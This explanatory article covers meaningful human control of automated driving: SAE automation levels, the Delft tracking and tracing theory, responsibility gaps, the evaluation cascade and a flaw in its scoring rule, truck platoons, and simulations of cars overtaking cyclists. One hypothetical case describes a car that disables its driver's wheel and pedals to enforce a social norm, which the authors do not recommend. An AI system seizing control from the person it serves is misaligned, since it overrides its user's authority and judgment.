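# Meaningful human control of automated driving and the handover of control to drivers

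## Levels of driving automation and the two conditions for human control

Driving automation is the use of hardware and software to do part or all of the driving continuously, rather than only in an emergency. Some cars hold their lane and their distance from the vehicle ahead while the driver watches. Others drive themselves on a motorway while the driver reads, and a few carry passengers through cities with nobody at the wheel. A car that cannot always make itself safe relies on a person either to supervise it or to take over when it signals.

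A system is under meaningful human control when it responds to human reasons and some person is rightly responsible for what it does. The phrase comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. Philosophers at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands published a theory of it in 2018, then worked with engineers and psychologists to apply it to cars. Because the theory depends on who does what in the car, this section first describes how driving tasks are divided between the driver and the system.

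### The six levels

The usual vocabulary comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which SAE International, an association of engineers, wrote with the standards body ISO. A revision has been in preparation since August 2023, according to the German standards body DIN's project entry, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*. The taxonomy has six levels, which differ mainly in who watches the road and responds to what happens on it, and who acts when the system fails or reaches the limit of what it can handle.

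| Level | Who steers and sets the speed | Who watches the road | Who acts at a failure or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1, driver assistance | The system does one, the driver the other | Driver | Driver |
| 2, partial automation | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3, conditional automation | System | System | Standby driver |
| 4, high automation | System | System | System |
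| 5, full automation | System | System | System |

Levels 4 and 5 give the same answers to both questions. They differ in their operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which an automated mode is designed to work. A Level 4 system might work only on motorways in fair weather, or only in one city centre. A Level 5 system would have to work wherever a typically skilled driver could reasonably drive. Božović (2026) explains in *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation, what does it take* that Waymo's robotaxis are Level 4 and why Level 5 is so hard to reach.

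An ordinary commute shows what the levels mean for the person in the driver's seat. She drives to the motorway, switches on the automation and heads for an exit half an hour away. On the way, the lane markings fade and then disappear.

In a Level 2 car, the driver supervises the system and watches the road throughout. When the lane markings disappear, she sees it and steers before the car can drift. She cannot count on a warning, because a Level 2 system recognises only some of the relevant objects and events. She also has to know where the system works, because SAE International expects Level 3 and Level 4 systems, but not Level 2 systems, to detect the limits of their operational design domain and prevent use outside it.

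In a Level 3 car, the driver is on standby and may be reading. The car gets past a short stretch of missing lane markings by using its map or following the vehicle ahead. If the markings stay missing, it issues a takeover request, the signal that she must resume driving. SAE International calls this a "request to intervene", and some laws call it a "transition demand". The car keeps driving for at least several seconds while she puts the book down and takes the wheel. SAE International also expects her to notice and act without a request if something like a burst tyre makes the car pull hard to one side.

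At Level 4 she may be asleep. If the car cannot handle the missing markings, it performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, meaning that it brings itself to a safer state, usually a stop. Shortly before her exit it alerts her to resume driving, since she has to drive the last few streets herself. Unlike with a takeover request, her safety does not depend on her response, because the car stops by itself if she stays asleep.

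Manufacturers assign these levels according to what the designers intend the system and the person to do, not by measurement. Under SAE International's definitions, a standby driver who has dozed off at Level 3 is therefore still the standby driver. The taxonomy does not address whether real people can do what the role requires. A level also does not depend on how much of a journey the automation covers. Walford (2026) reports in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News* that Mercedes-Benz is introducing a system in the United States that works from the start of a trip to its destination, with early access in some Californian cities from December 2026, but that the product remains a driver-assistance system.

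### Two meanings of "dual-mode"

In the broad sense, a dual-mode vehicle is a car that either a person or its automated system can drive. SAE International's stricter definition requires that the system can make complete trips within its operational design domain with nobody in the car driving or standing by, and that a person in the driver's seat can also make complete trips. SAE International classes a car that drives itself only in motorway traffic jams as a conventional vehicle, not a dual-mode one, because somebody has to drive it for part of every trip.

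The Delft papers use "dual-mode" in the broad sense, which can mislead. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, give Tesla's Autopilot as their example of a dual-mode system. They also classify Autopilot as Level 2 and note that its driver must stay vigilant and ready to take the wheel at any moment, so a person has to supervise its "automated mode" throughout. An argument about inattentive supervisors applies to that kind of car, but not to a dual-mode car whose automated mode never relies on the driver.

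### From weapons to cars

SAE International strongly discourages using the word "control" to describe the roles of driver and system because it has too many technical, legal and popular meanings. The Delft theory adds another meaning, which was first applied to weapons.

Critics objected to weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention on three grounds: machines could not draw the distinctions that the laws of war require, such as between civilians and combatants; it was wrong in principle to let a machine decide over life and death; and there might be nobody to hold responsible after an unlawful killing. In response, the campaign group Article 36 proposed the principle that humans, not computers and their algorithms, should remain in control of decisions to use lethal force and morally responsible for them. Many states and scholars agreed. But Santoni de Sio and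 van den Hoven (2018) observed in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that policy-makers and engineers had no detailed theory of what the principle meant, and so could not derive rules or designs from it.

Their own theory starts from the philosophy of free will. In a 1998 book, John Fischer and Mark Ravizza asked what makes people responsible for everyday actions. They are compatibilists, who hold that a person can be responsible for an action even if it has ordinary causes in the brain and the environment. On their account, responsibility requires "guidance control", which has two parts. First, the process that leads to the action must respond to reasons, meaning that in a sufficient range of situations, a strong reason to act otherwise would lead the person to do so. An agoraphobic who sees a stranger in need of rescue but cannot make himself step into the street fails this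 test. Second, the process must be the person's own, in the sense that she has taken responsibility for it. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has taken responsibility for that way of deciding, and so cannot disclaim responsibility for the result.

Fischer and Ravizza's idea of guidance control concerns how a single person's mind works. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend it to machines by treating an automated system as part of the process through which people act. If this extension holds, handing a decision to a machine does not by itself end human responsibility, and the two parts of guidance control become two requirements for designers.

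### Tracking and tracing

The first requirement is tracking. A system must "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", however many devices or layers of software separate the person from the effect. The word comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, and it involves claims about what would happen if things were different. Let P be a fact that matters morally, say that a child is on the road. The system tracks P if two conditionals hold:

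- If P were true, the system would register it.
- If P were false, the system would not register it.

Tracking also requires that the system's behaviour would change if the relevant people's reasons changed. A good record is not enough, because a system can reach the right answers in the wrong way. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies without error but was found to be detecting snow in the background, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. They do not demand perfection, and accept that somebody must set a reliability threshold for each purpose.

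The second requirement is tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio describe this second condition more simply as appreciating one's own moral responsibility for the system's behaviour. Tracing generalises a familiar judgement about drunk drivers. A drunk driver may be incapable of responsible action at the moment of the crash, but we trace the responsibility back to the decision to drink. With complex machines, we may trace it to somebody else, such as a designer who misunderstood the system or made it impossible for its user to check.

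Each condition can fail while the other holds. For example, a lorry might pull out across the path of a partially automated car on a main road. The car's driver helped to develop the system. She knows that its camera often misses a pale trailer against a bright sky, and she accepts that she will answer for whatever the car does. But she is not looking at the road, nothing in the car checks whether she is, and neither she nor the car brakes. Tracing holds because one person both understands the system and accepts responsibility for it. Tracking fails because everyone had reason to want the car to brake, and the car and driver together did not respond to those reasons.

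With a different car and driver, tracking can hold while tracing fails. In this case, the car brakes dependably for crossing traffic in glare, rain and darkness, and follows the traffic rules, as its driver and everyone around it would want. It stops for the lorry and nobody is hurt, so tracking holds. The driver, however, thinks the car can cope with anything and does not consider herself responsible for its behaviour. The engineers know exactly where its limits lie, but consider that the driver took on all responsibility when she accepted the terms and conditions. Tracing fails because the engineers have the knowledge, while the responsibility, if anyone has it, lies with the driver.

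A 2016 crash arguably involved both failures. A Tesla Model S on Autopilot drove into a lorry that was crossing the road, and the Tesla's driver died. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio arrange a driver's aims on a scale, by how closely each influences what the car does. They accept that the car obeyed its driver in a narrow sense, since it would have slowed if he had braked. But it did not respond to his wider aim of arriving safely, because it neither detected the lorry nor stopped when he failed to react to repeated warnings. As for tracing, the driver may have lacked the training and experience to judge the system's limits or his own.

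A system can be under meaningful human control without being good. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack satisfies both conditions and is clearly to blame. The theory also does not settle whose reasons count. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that an automated car should follow the traffic rules and some unwritten conventions of the road, but perhaps not one driver's unusual interpretation of them. People who disagree about whose reasons count will also disagree about whether a given car is under control, and measuring the car cannot settle the disagreement. The theory's breadth does have a practical benefit, because if a car cannot deal safely with cyclists, a city can improve tracking by giving automated cars a separate lane.

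### Responsibility gaps

A responsibility gap is a situation in which harm occurs and nobody can rightly be held responsible for it. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the idea in 2004 with a dilemma about machines that learn. Responsibility requires knowledge and control, and learning machines undermine both, so society must give up either the machines or the responsibility. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, reply that Matthias had described only one gap, and that there are at least four:

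- Culpability: people contribute to an avoidable harm, but each has a legitimate excuse, so nobody deserves the blame.
- Moral accountability: people cannot explain to one another why the system they build or use behaved as it did.
- Public accountability: officials cannot explain and justify to the public a decision that depended on such a system.
- Active responsibility: those who design or use the system do not recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it.

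Active responsibility is forward-looking, so a gap in it can exist long before anyone is hurt. The culpability gap is closest to Matthias's worry. It can arise in driving because a single journey involves a driver, a carmaker, its software suppliers, the other drivers whose data trained the system, and the agencies that set standards, regulate traffic and issue licences. Each may have been unable to foresee the result of their combined actions. Large bureaucracies created this problem well before machine learning, and opaque software makes it worse.

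Not everyone finds the gaps troubling. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller pointed out in 2016 that bridges sometimes collapse despite every reasonable precaution, and that we accept this without holding anyone responsible. They think we can accept the same of automated systems, provided that the risk to each person is as low as technology allows. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps are tolerable, but reply that engineers have settled standards of reasonable care for bridges, whereas people still dispute what those standards should be for AI. This reply seems right as far as it goes, though it suggests that better standards could close the gap. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) rejects the concept as defective and proposes replacing it with two narrower ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" (gaps to do with knowledge) and "control misalignments".

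### Being in the loop, and being liable

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that neither keeping a person in the driver's seat nor making somebody legally liable is enough to ensure meaningful human control. A person can be "in the loop" and still have little influence. Someone whose only task is to press a button when a light comes on, for example, has neither the information nor the options to change much. Even a person with real causal power may lack meaningful control. A supervising driver can stop the car by braking, but this helps little if she cannot react in time or misunderstands what the car will do by itself.

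Some forms of liability, such as strict liability, require little more than a causal link to the harm, and a legislature can attach them to almost anyone. Criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, which a statute cannot give a driver. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues, 2022) describes people who remain in the loop, or legally liable, after they have lost the ability to steer a system effectively. Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the position of a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent.

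## The Dutch research programme and its score for tracing responsibility

Tracking and tracing describe what control requires, but they give engineers nothing to measure. Between 2017 and 2021, a team at Delft University of Technology worked on making them measurable in a project called Meaningful Human Control over Automated Driving Systems. One result was the evaluation cascade, a method for scoring how far a car and the people around it satisfy the tracing condition. The method is good at exposing weak points, but its rule for combining scores can give the maximum score to an arrangement in which nobody meets the condition.

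### The project and its partners

The Netherlands Organisation for Scientific Research (NWO), the national research funder, paid for at least part of the work. The team's philosophers worked on how to define control and how it relates to moral and legal responsibility. Psychologists studied how automation affects drivers' abilities and motivation, and traffic engineers studied how to keep control in traffic that mixes people and machines.

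The theory required this mixture because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven had argued that tracing concerns social and institutional practices as well as machines. With assisted cruise control, for example, somebody has to decide which tasks the driver should keep and also find out whether drivers are able and motivated to do them when needed.

The project therefore recruited the institutions that approve cars and test drivers. According to SWOV's *Meaningful Human Control over Automated Driving Systems*, a notice from the Dutch road safety research institute, the participants included the vehicle authority RDW, the driver licensing body CBR, the road authority RWS and the infrastructure ministry. Toyota, the lorry maker DAF, the transport operator Transdev, the consultancy Royal HaskoningDHV and a law firm also took part. Santoni de Sio and colleagues thank insurance firms and a motorists'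 organisation as well, without naming them.

At the launch, TU Delft announced three use cases:

- dual-mode cars in mixed traffic;
- pods, which are small driverless vehicles that a person may supervise from a distance;
- truck platoons, in which lorries follow one another closely under automated control.

TU Delft's *Dissemination*, a list of the project's publications and talks, includes presentations to the project's partners RDW, CBR and Royal HaskoningDHV. One of the project's psychologists, Daniël Heikoop, had moved to CBR by 2021. Santoni de Sio and colleagues also report that the findings reached a European Commission expert group, the United Nations body that harmonises vehicle rules, and the Dutch legislation on experiments with self-driving vehicles. This is evidence of contact more than of influence, because they do not name a rule that changed as a result.

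### What the pandemic prevented

The team had prepared a large driving-simulator study of personality and takeover requests. It would have divided participants by the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), then measured their workload during a takeover request and how well they responded to an audible one. COVID-19 restrictions made this impossible, so the researchers instead ran two studies with one participant each to check that the planned measurements worked.

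These small studies found that a measure of heart-rate variability picked up changes in workload during a takeover request, that lane keeping showed a learning curve over 81 repetitions, and that an experiment could distinguish levels of urgency in the request. These results help in designing experiments, but they provide almost no evidence about how drivers in general respond. The project did collect personality questionnaires from two larger groups, of 103 and 120 people. In the group of 120, people trusted automated driving about equally whatever their personality, although the researchers found a moderate correlation between personality and trust among some of the women.

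Most applications of the framework were therefore desk research and simulation, with little feedback from real roads. Santoni de Sio and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that they considered only safety and responsibility, leaving out values such as privacy and fairness. They also did not work out how institutions should adopt the framework. When the project ended, they still listed remotely supervised Level 4 vehicles, the category closest to the pods, as a topic for future research.

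### Tracing applied to three crashes

In *Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads*, Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues (2020) applied the tracing condition, in words rather than scores, to three crashes: the 2016 Tesla collision with a lorry in Florida, the 2018 collision in Arizona in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, and a Tesla's collision with a parked police car in California two months later. In each, the automated system was steering and controlling the speed, and the person in the driver's seat failed to prevent the crash.

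The Uber case shows how a design can depend on a person without supporting her. The system detected the pedestrian about six seconds before impact and determined at 1.3 seconds that the car needed to brake. Uber had disabled emergency braking during automated driving and relied on the operator to pay attention. She was distracted, and Uber had not designed the system to alert her that braking was needed.

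Calvert and colleagues split the tracing condition into a practical part and a moral part when they assess the drivers. They doubt that the drivers could properly understand what the systems would do or how well they could react themselves, because people who only monitor tend to lose awareness of the situation and respond slowly. The moral part is easier to satisfy, because drivers can understand that they may have to answer for a crash if they do not do their part. They can understand this even if they misjudge their ability to do it, so they may recognise a responsibility that they cannot fulfil.

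A table in the same paper lists who might hold meaningful control at each level of automation: the driver and the system's designer for Levels 1 to 3, and the designer alone for Levels 4 and 5. It also lists the driver as monitoring throughout Levels 1 to 3. Under SAE International's definitions, this is correct for a supervising driver but not for a standby driver, who need not watch the road.

### How the evaluation cascade works

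The cascade turns this kind of assessment into numbers. It came out of the project's engineering strand. In that strand, *A human centric framework for the analysis of automated driving systems* (Calvert, Heikoop and colleagues, 2019) breaks the car and driver down into components and proposes a way to apply the theory, with four example applications. Its intended readers are manufacturers, software developers and the authorities that license vehicles and drivers.

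An assessor scores four aspects on a six-point scale from 0 to 5:

- A, operational control: how far somebody or something is actually driving the car.
- B, involvement: how far a human being is involved.
- C, understanding: how well a person can understand and use the system.
- D, moral awareness: how well a person can understand their own moral responsibility for the system.

Aspects C and D are the two halves of the tracing condition. A and B come first because there is nothing to control unless something is driving, and no human control unless a human is involved. As Santoni de Sio and colleagues describe the procedure, the assessor then works as follows:

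1. Score every relevant agent, such as the driver and the designer, on each aspect.
2. For each aspect, keep only the highest score that anyone achieved.
3. Go down the list from A to D. At each step, compare the aspect's highest score with the result carried down from the step before, and carry forward the lower of the two.
4. Take the result at D as the final tracing score.

The results carried forward are called critical scores. Aspect A is the only aspect for which the machine can also earn the score. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2024) adapted the cascade for firefighting robots in *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*. They score the human and the robot separately for operational control and keep the higher number.

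The project's published example is a dual-mode car in the broad sense. According to Verhagen and colleagues, it assumes an inattentive driver who struggles to retake control. The critical scores are 5 for operational control, 4 for involvement, 2 for understanding and 2 for moral awareness, so the final score is 2 out of 5. The automated system drives competently and a human is clearly involved, but nobody understands the system well enough. This result applies only to a car that relies on its driver to take over.

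These are critical scores, so a low score at one step can pull down the next. The raw score for understanding must also have been 2, because the score carried down to it was 4. The 2 for moral awareness may mean that the people involved had a poor grasp of their responsibility, or that they deserved a 4 or 5 that the previous step cut to 2. These two possibilities call for different remedies, but the final score is the same in both.

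The scores are also judgements, and nobody tested drivers to arrive at the 2 for understanding. In *A Conceptual Control System Description of Cooperative and Automated Driving*, Calvert and Mecacci (2020) give assessors somewhat more guidance by dividing tracing into "knowledge and capacity" and "moral awareness". Knowledge comes from experience and from training, which may be formal, like driving lessons, or informal, like reading the manual. Capacity depends on the kind of task, from planning a route to making movements without thinking. Moral awareness requires a person to know generally accepted values and understand their own role. Calvert and Mecacci also treat control as a matter of degree, and put part of the theory into equations for a simulated car overtaking a cyclist.

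### When one person knows and another takes responsibility

A hypothetical case shows what goes wrong when the assessor keeps the best score for each aspect. A Level 2 car often fails to register a stationary vehicle at motorway speed. The manufacturer's chief engineer knows this limit exactly, but thinks that whoever sits at the wheel must answer for every crash. The driver fully accepts that she must answer for whatever the car does, but believes that it brakes for everything. She is watching the road and sees a broken-down van in her lane in time to stop, but she waits for the car to brake. By the time she realises that it will not, she can no longer stop.

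An assessor might fill in the cascade like this:

| Aspect | Automated system | Chief engineer | Driver | Highest score | Critical score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, operational control | 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| B, involvement | not scored | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| C, understanding | not scored | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| D, moral awareness | not scored | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The final score is 5 out of 5, but the tracing condition fails. Santoni de Sio and colleagues require at least one agent to have both technical expertise and moral awareness, but the engineer has only the expertise and the driver only the awareness. The procedure that Santoni de Sio and colleagues set out does not check whether the best scores for C and D belong to the same person.

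The mistake lies in the order of two operations. The cascade first takes the highest score across people for each aspect, and then the lowest across aspects:

final score = min(highest A, highest B, highest C, highest D)

The condition requires the opposite order for C and D. The assessor should first take the lower of each person's scores for understanding and moral awareness, and then take the highest of those results. The lower score is 1 for both the engineer and the driver, so the corrected score is 1 instead of 5.

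Santoni de Sio and colleagues justify keeping the highest score by arguing that one agent who performs an aspect perfectly may already guarantee control. This is reasonable for operational control, since a car needs only one competent driver at a time. It does not work for understanding and moral awareness, because the tracing condition is meant to ensure that the same person has both.

The published procedure can overstate tracing but never understate it, because nobody's lower score can exceed the highest score that anyone achieved on either aspect. The corrected score for the dual-mode car would therefore be at most 2 out of 5, and might be lower if the understanding and the moral awareness came from different people. A regulator who relied on a high score, however, would have to check whose scores went into it.

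A defender of the cascade could reply that organisations routinely divide knowledge and responsibility. The head of a car company may not understand the software but can ask those who do, and the original condition is satisfied by somebody who is "in a position to understand". That is a good reason to give such a person a higher score for understanding, but it does not apply to the driver in the example, who has no engineer to ask and no reason to think she needs one.

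### What experts thought of the score

Verhagen and colleagues discussed the cascade with five specialists from engineering, law, human factors and computer science, all of whom had published on meaningful human control. Most found it valuable, and none knew of a better way to quantify tracing. Some thought it missed aspects of the tracing condition, and most thought it needed adapting to each context. These findings come from a single discussion, and one researcher coded the transcript, so they reflect the views of a few well-informed people and do not test the method.

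The main advice from Verhagen and colleagues was to look at all the scores, not just the last one. They illustrate why with two hypothetical robot operators. An overloaded operator has critical scores of 3, 3, 0 and 0, and an inexperienced one has 3, 3, 2 and 2. The overloaded operator does worse overall, but only because of one weakness, being unable to interact with the robot under that workload. Reducing the flow of messages might fix it. The inexperienced operator has three weaknesses to correct.

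The specialists also opposed setting a pass mark, because they considered the scores too subjective and thought that designers should aim for the highest tracing they can achieve. One objected that "a threshold is a way of automating the decision". This is a fair warning about false precision, but without a threshold, authorities need some other way to decide whether to approve a vehicle.

To make the scores less subjective, Verhagen and colleagues propose pausing a simulation at random moments and asking the operator what is happening and what the robot will do next. They would also count how often the operator intervenes when the robot keeps a moral decision it should have handed over. Both measures could be adapted to drivers. Their version scores only the operator, so it avoids the fault in the invented case, where the best scores for understanding and moral awareness could come from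 different people. However, it leaves out the designer's contribution.

### Truck platoons

Several drivers share control of a lorry platoon. The lorries exchange data by radio, which lets each one react to the vehicle ahead almost immediately and follow it closely enough to reduce air resistance and save fuel. In *Full platoon control in Truck Platooning*, Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues (2018) consider a gap of 0.3 seconds, which is less than seven metres at 80 kilometres an hour. The drivers behind the leader are supposed to monitor their own lorries, but they can see little except the back of the trailer ahead, and the gap is shorter than their reaction time.

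Calvert and colleagues imagine a platoon driving from Eindhoven to the port of Rotterdam. The leading driver, John, has had bad experiences with the signposted exit and decides to skip it without telling anybody. Some of the drivers behind him notice, grab the wheel and take the exit. The rest follow John and are stranded in a provincial town. The company's chief executive dismisses them for sleeping on the job, on the grounds that they only had to turn the wheel.

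The paper concludes that John alone was in meaningful control. The platoon followed his plan, he understood that his lorry set the route, and he knew that he would have to answer for it. The drivers who stayed behind him were not in meaningful control, because their lorries followed his plan instead of theirs. The drivers who reached Rotterdam were not in meaningful control either. Their lorries obeyed when they turned the wheel, but would have carried them past the exit if they had been slower to notice. They were lucky to be watching the road at the right moment.

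This argument is persuasive about the followers, but the verdict on John depends on the authors' assumption that he understands the platoon and his responsibility. The only harm in the story is a late delivery. A sudden obstacle would be a harder test, because John would need to know the state of every lorry and driver behind him.

Their design advice takes this into account. The leader should receive information about the other vehicles and drivers, and the followers should receive information about the platoon, especially before they resume driving. A following driver should not be responsible for the lorry's physical movement while it is in the platoon. The leader should control another lorry only while his plans are compatible with its driver's. A lorry programmed with its own driver's destination would have left at the correct exit by itself, so more automation could give that driver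 more meaningful control.

In *How to ensure control of cooperative vehicle and truck platoons*, Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues (2021) returned to the subject at greater length, with two further hypothetical cases and an analysis of the driver's role. They found that the technology had progressed but that problems remained with the conditions in which platoons can operate and with what drivers can do. They agreed with the original theory that formally appointing somebody as responsible is not enough.

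### Work after 2021

Members of the team have continued the programme. In *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*, Mecacci, Calvert and Santoni de Sio (2023) applied the theory to coordination between people and automated vehicles on the same roads. Calvert, Johnsen and George (2024) wrote *Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control* for a research handbook that Mecacci and Santoni de Sio co-edited. At Delft, van Arem and Calvert supervised Suryana's doctoral thesis, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*.

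Two publications from 2026 apply newer methods to the two conditions. *CARE-Drive* concerns tracking in cars driven by vision-language models, which process images and text together. Earlier methods were used on systems built from separate modules, where engineers could write the relevant people and their reasons into the decision process. Engineers cannot do this in a vision-language model, so *CARE-Drive* tests from the outside whether the model's decisions change when the human reasons change. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* combines driving measurements with questionnaires and drivers' comments. It evaluates only the driver of a partially automated car, not the manufacturer or the authorities.

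## How a car can follow human reasons

The evaluation cascade scores tracing. Tracking requires a car's behaviour to change with the relevant reasons of the relevant people. It needs a different kind of analysis because one movement of the car can serve several reasons, and those reasons can conflict. The Delft philosophers proposed a way to order these reasons, and engineers have since turned parts of the idea into equations, mostly for overtaking a cyclist.

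### Michon's three levels of driving

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio begin with a model from traffic psychology that John Michon published in 1985. It divides driving into three levels:

- Strategic: planning the trip, such as choosing a destination and route.
- Tactical: carrying out manoeuvres, such as overtaking or changing lanes.
- Operational: steering, braking and accelerating.

Each level constrains the one below it. A driver who plans to leave at the next exit has to change lanes, which requires turning the wheel.

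The model suggests that a person controls a car to the extent that it responds to her plans, manoeuvres or operations, and loses control only when it responds to none of them. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio find this too weak. A car that merely went where its driver told it to would count as controlled, even if she did not understand how it got there and would never have accepted the risks involved. The idea also applies equally to people and machines, so software that works the steering would be in operational control, although only a person can be responsible for a crash.

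### The proximity scale

Their alternative draws on the philosophy of action, which studies how reasons explain what people do. Elizabeth Anscombe pointed out in 1957 that an intention may accompany an action or come long before it. Michael Bratman added that distant intentions usually belong to plans, which limit what a person can consistently intend next. Joseph Raz argued that rules and norms are reasons for action too. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio combine these ideas in a "proximity scale", which orders reasons by how closely they influence what a system does. A society's norms and values, including its traffic laws, are at the distal end. A driver's plans come next, and her immediate intentions, such as to brake now, are at the proximal end.

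In one example, a car steers right because the driver intends to leave the motorway. She is leaving it to go home, where she wants to get to bed early so that she will do well at work the next day. These reasons all explain the same movement, and each is more distal than the one before. Distal reasons are usually more complex, and they affect the car only through more proximal ones. Whether a reason is proximal does not depend on absolute time. Someone on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars must wait about 14 minutes for it to respond, but the intention to avoid a crater is still proximal.

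On this scale, the Tesla in the 2016 crash tracked its driver's proximal intentions, as a car with no automation does, but it did not track his more distal plan to arrive safely. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that more automation can increase human control if it makes the car respond better to distal reasons.

The scale does not say which reason should win a conflict. As an illustration, they give a car two rules:

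1. Respond to a proximal reason if and only if it does not conflict with a more distal one.
2. Respond to the most proximal reason that rule 1 allows.

Two stories illustrate the rules. Lucy dislikes the autopilot and drives home by hand in thick fog. The car lets her until it detects a wreck in her lane, then swerves around it because her intention to drive straight on conflicts with her plan to get home safely. John reaches the same wreck with the autopilot on. He knows he has a duty to stop and help, but he is tired, so he grabs the wheel and accelerates. Because the duty to help is a social norm that overrides both his intention and his plan, the car disables the wheel and pedals, pulls over, calls the emergency services and tells him to get out and help.

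Mecacci and Santoni de Sio do not recommend John's car, and they say that a different policy could favour individual freedom. They also consider the objection that no foreseeable machine could understand reasons well enough to apply such rules, and reply that people and well-designed roads can supply some of the responsiveness. That reply does not help with John's car, which has to recognise an accident, a legal duty and a driver who is trying to avoid it.

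### Overtaking a cyclist, step by step

The two rules apply to ordinary manoeuvres, such as overtaking a cyclist. Suppose a driver is late for a train and her car is driving itself along a country road. The law requires a car to leave 1.5 metres when it overtakes a cyclist. The centre line is broken, so the car may cross it when the other lane is clear.

| Situation | What the car does | Whose reason it follows |
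|---|---|---|
| The road ahead is empty | Drives at the speed limit | The driver's plan to catch her train, up to the limit set by the law |
| It reaches a cyclist while a van is approaching | Slows down and stays behind | The legislature's, because the car cannot leave 1.5 metres |
| The driver presses the accelerator to squeeze past | Ignores the pedal | The legislature's, over the driver's immediate intention |
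| The van has gone and the other lane is clear | Pulls out and overtakes | The driver's plan, with the law setting the distance |
| The cyclist is safely behind | Returns to its lane and to the speed limit | The driver's plan, again within the law |

The law takes priority in every conflict here, but the driver's hurry still explains why the car overtakes. The cyclist's reasons count only as far as the law protects them. If she hates having a car close behind her, neither rule makes the car drop back.

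A solid centre line would change the outcome. If the car could not leave 1.5 metres without crossing the line, the rules would keep it behind the cyclist for as long as she stayed on that road. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision*, simulated a similar problem and let the car break the rule. They gave the driver, the cyclist and a road policymaker a score each, from 0 to 1, for how well the car's behaviour satisfied them:

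- The driver's score falls once the car has spent 10 seconds within 12 metres of the cyclist.
- The cyclist's score falls when the car comes within 8 metres, and falls further if it stays there for more than 5 seconds.
- The policymaker's score falls as the car moves across the centre line.

If any score drops below 0.7, the car looks for a new path, and its planner may temporarily relax the ban on entering the other lane. Without this mechanism, the simulated car stayed behind the cyclist and took 35 seconds to reach its goal. With it, the car briefly crossed the line after the driver's score fell below the threshold at 11.5 seconds, and it reached its goal in 18 seconds.

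With the formula and settings that Suryana and colleagues used, the policymaker's score stays above 0.7 until the car is about 1.8 metres over the line. This turns a ban on crossing into a tolerance whose size an engineer has set, which is a decision about the law. Mecacci and colleagues object to designers letting cars break traffic rules just because human drivers do, since designers have no democratic authority to change the law. Suryana and colleagues accept that their mechanism only detects a conflict, without determining how to resolve it, and that its thresholds cannot show whether it is safe to pass with oncoming traffic.

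Strict obedience has its own drawback if the driver can take over. Only one of the experts consulted for *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) said explicitly that the car should stay behind the cyclist. Several expected the driver to take control and overtake. A car that always waits may therefore leave overtaking, the riskiest part of the trip, to an impatient driver.

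*CARE-Drive* asked vision-language models whether to overtake. It compared their decisions with and without a list of human reasons in the prompt, while varying three factors: the time to a collision with oncoming traffic, the presence of a vehicle behind and the time spent waiting. Adding the reasons moved the decisions closer to what experts recommended, but the models responded more to some of the three factors than to others. Since the prompt supplied the reasons, this is evidence that a model can act on reasons it is given, but not that it would recognise them unprompted on the road.

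### A simulated car that learns to overtake

Calvert and Mecacci tried to express meaningful human control itself as a number. They simulated a Level 4 car that meets a cyclist 200 times and has up to a minute each time to overtake. The cyclist rides at 4 metres per second and weaves from side to side, partly at random, while the car would like to travel at 12. In outline, the equations are:

control = tracking + tracing

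tracking = safety + progress

tracing = knowledge × capacity

Safety represents the general wish to avoid accidents and frightening situations. It rises with the car's distance from the cyclist and from the centre line, and falls with its speed. Progress represents the driver's wish for a quick trip, and falls the longer the car takes to pass the cyclist. Knowledge grows with every encounter. Capacity depends on the share of past encounters in which the cyclist moved into the path of the overtaking car.

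The car starts to overtake when

2 × knowledge × capacity × safety > progress

The 2 only balances the scales and has no physical meaning. When the car first catches up with the cyclist, its progress score is high and it waits. As that score drops, the car accepts a lower safety score, and it overtakes once the cyclist weaves far enough to one side. It then completes the manoeuvre without reassessing, even if the cyclist swerves back. For each bad experience so far, the car aims to leave one more centimetre of space.

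Over the 200 encounters, bad experiences became rarer, the car got past the cyclist sooner and the control score rose. The increase in travel time mentioned in the discussion contradicts these results and is probably a slip. Calvert and Mecacci present the simulation as a demonstration and list their assumptions. They chose parameter values that kept the model stable, and they had no evidence for adding tracking to tracing or for weighting them equally. They assumed that the driver or the designers were aware of their responsibility. They left out norms and laws as too complex, so the car has no legal passing distance to keep.

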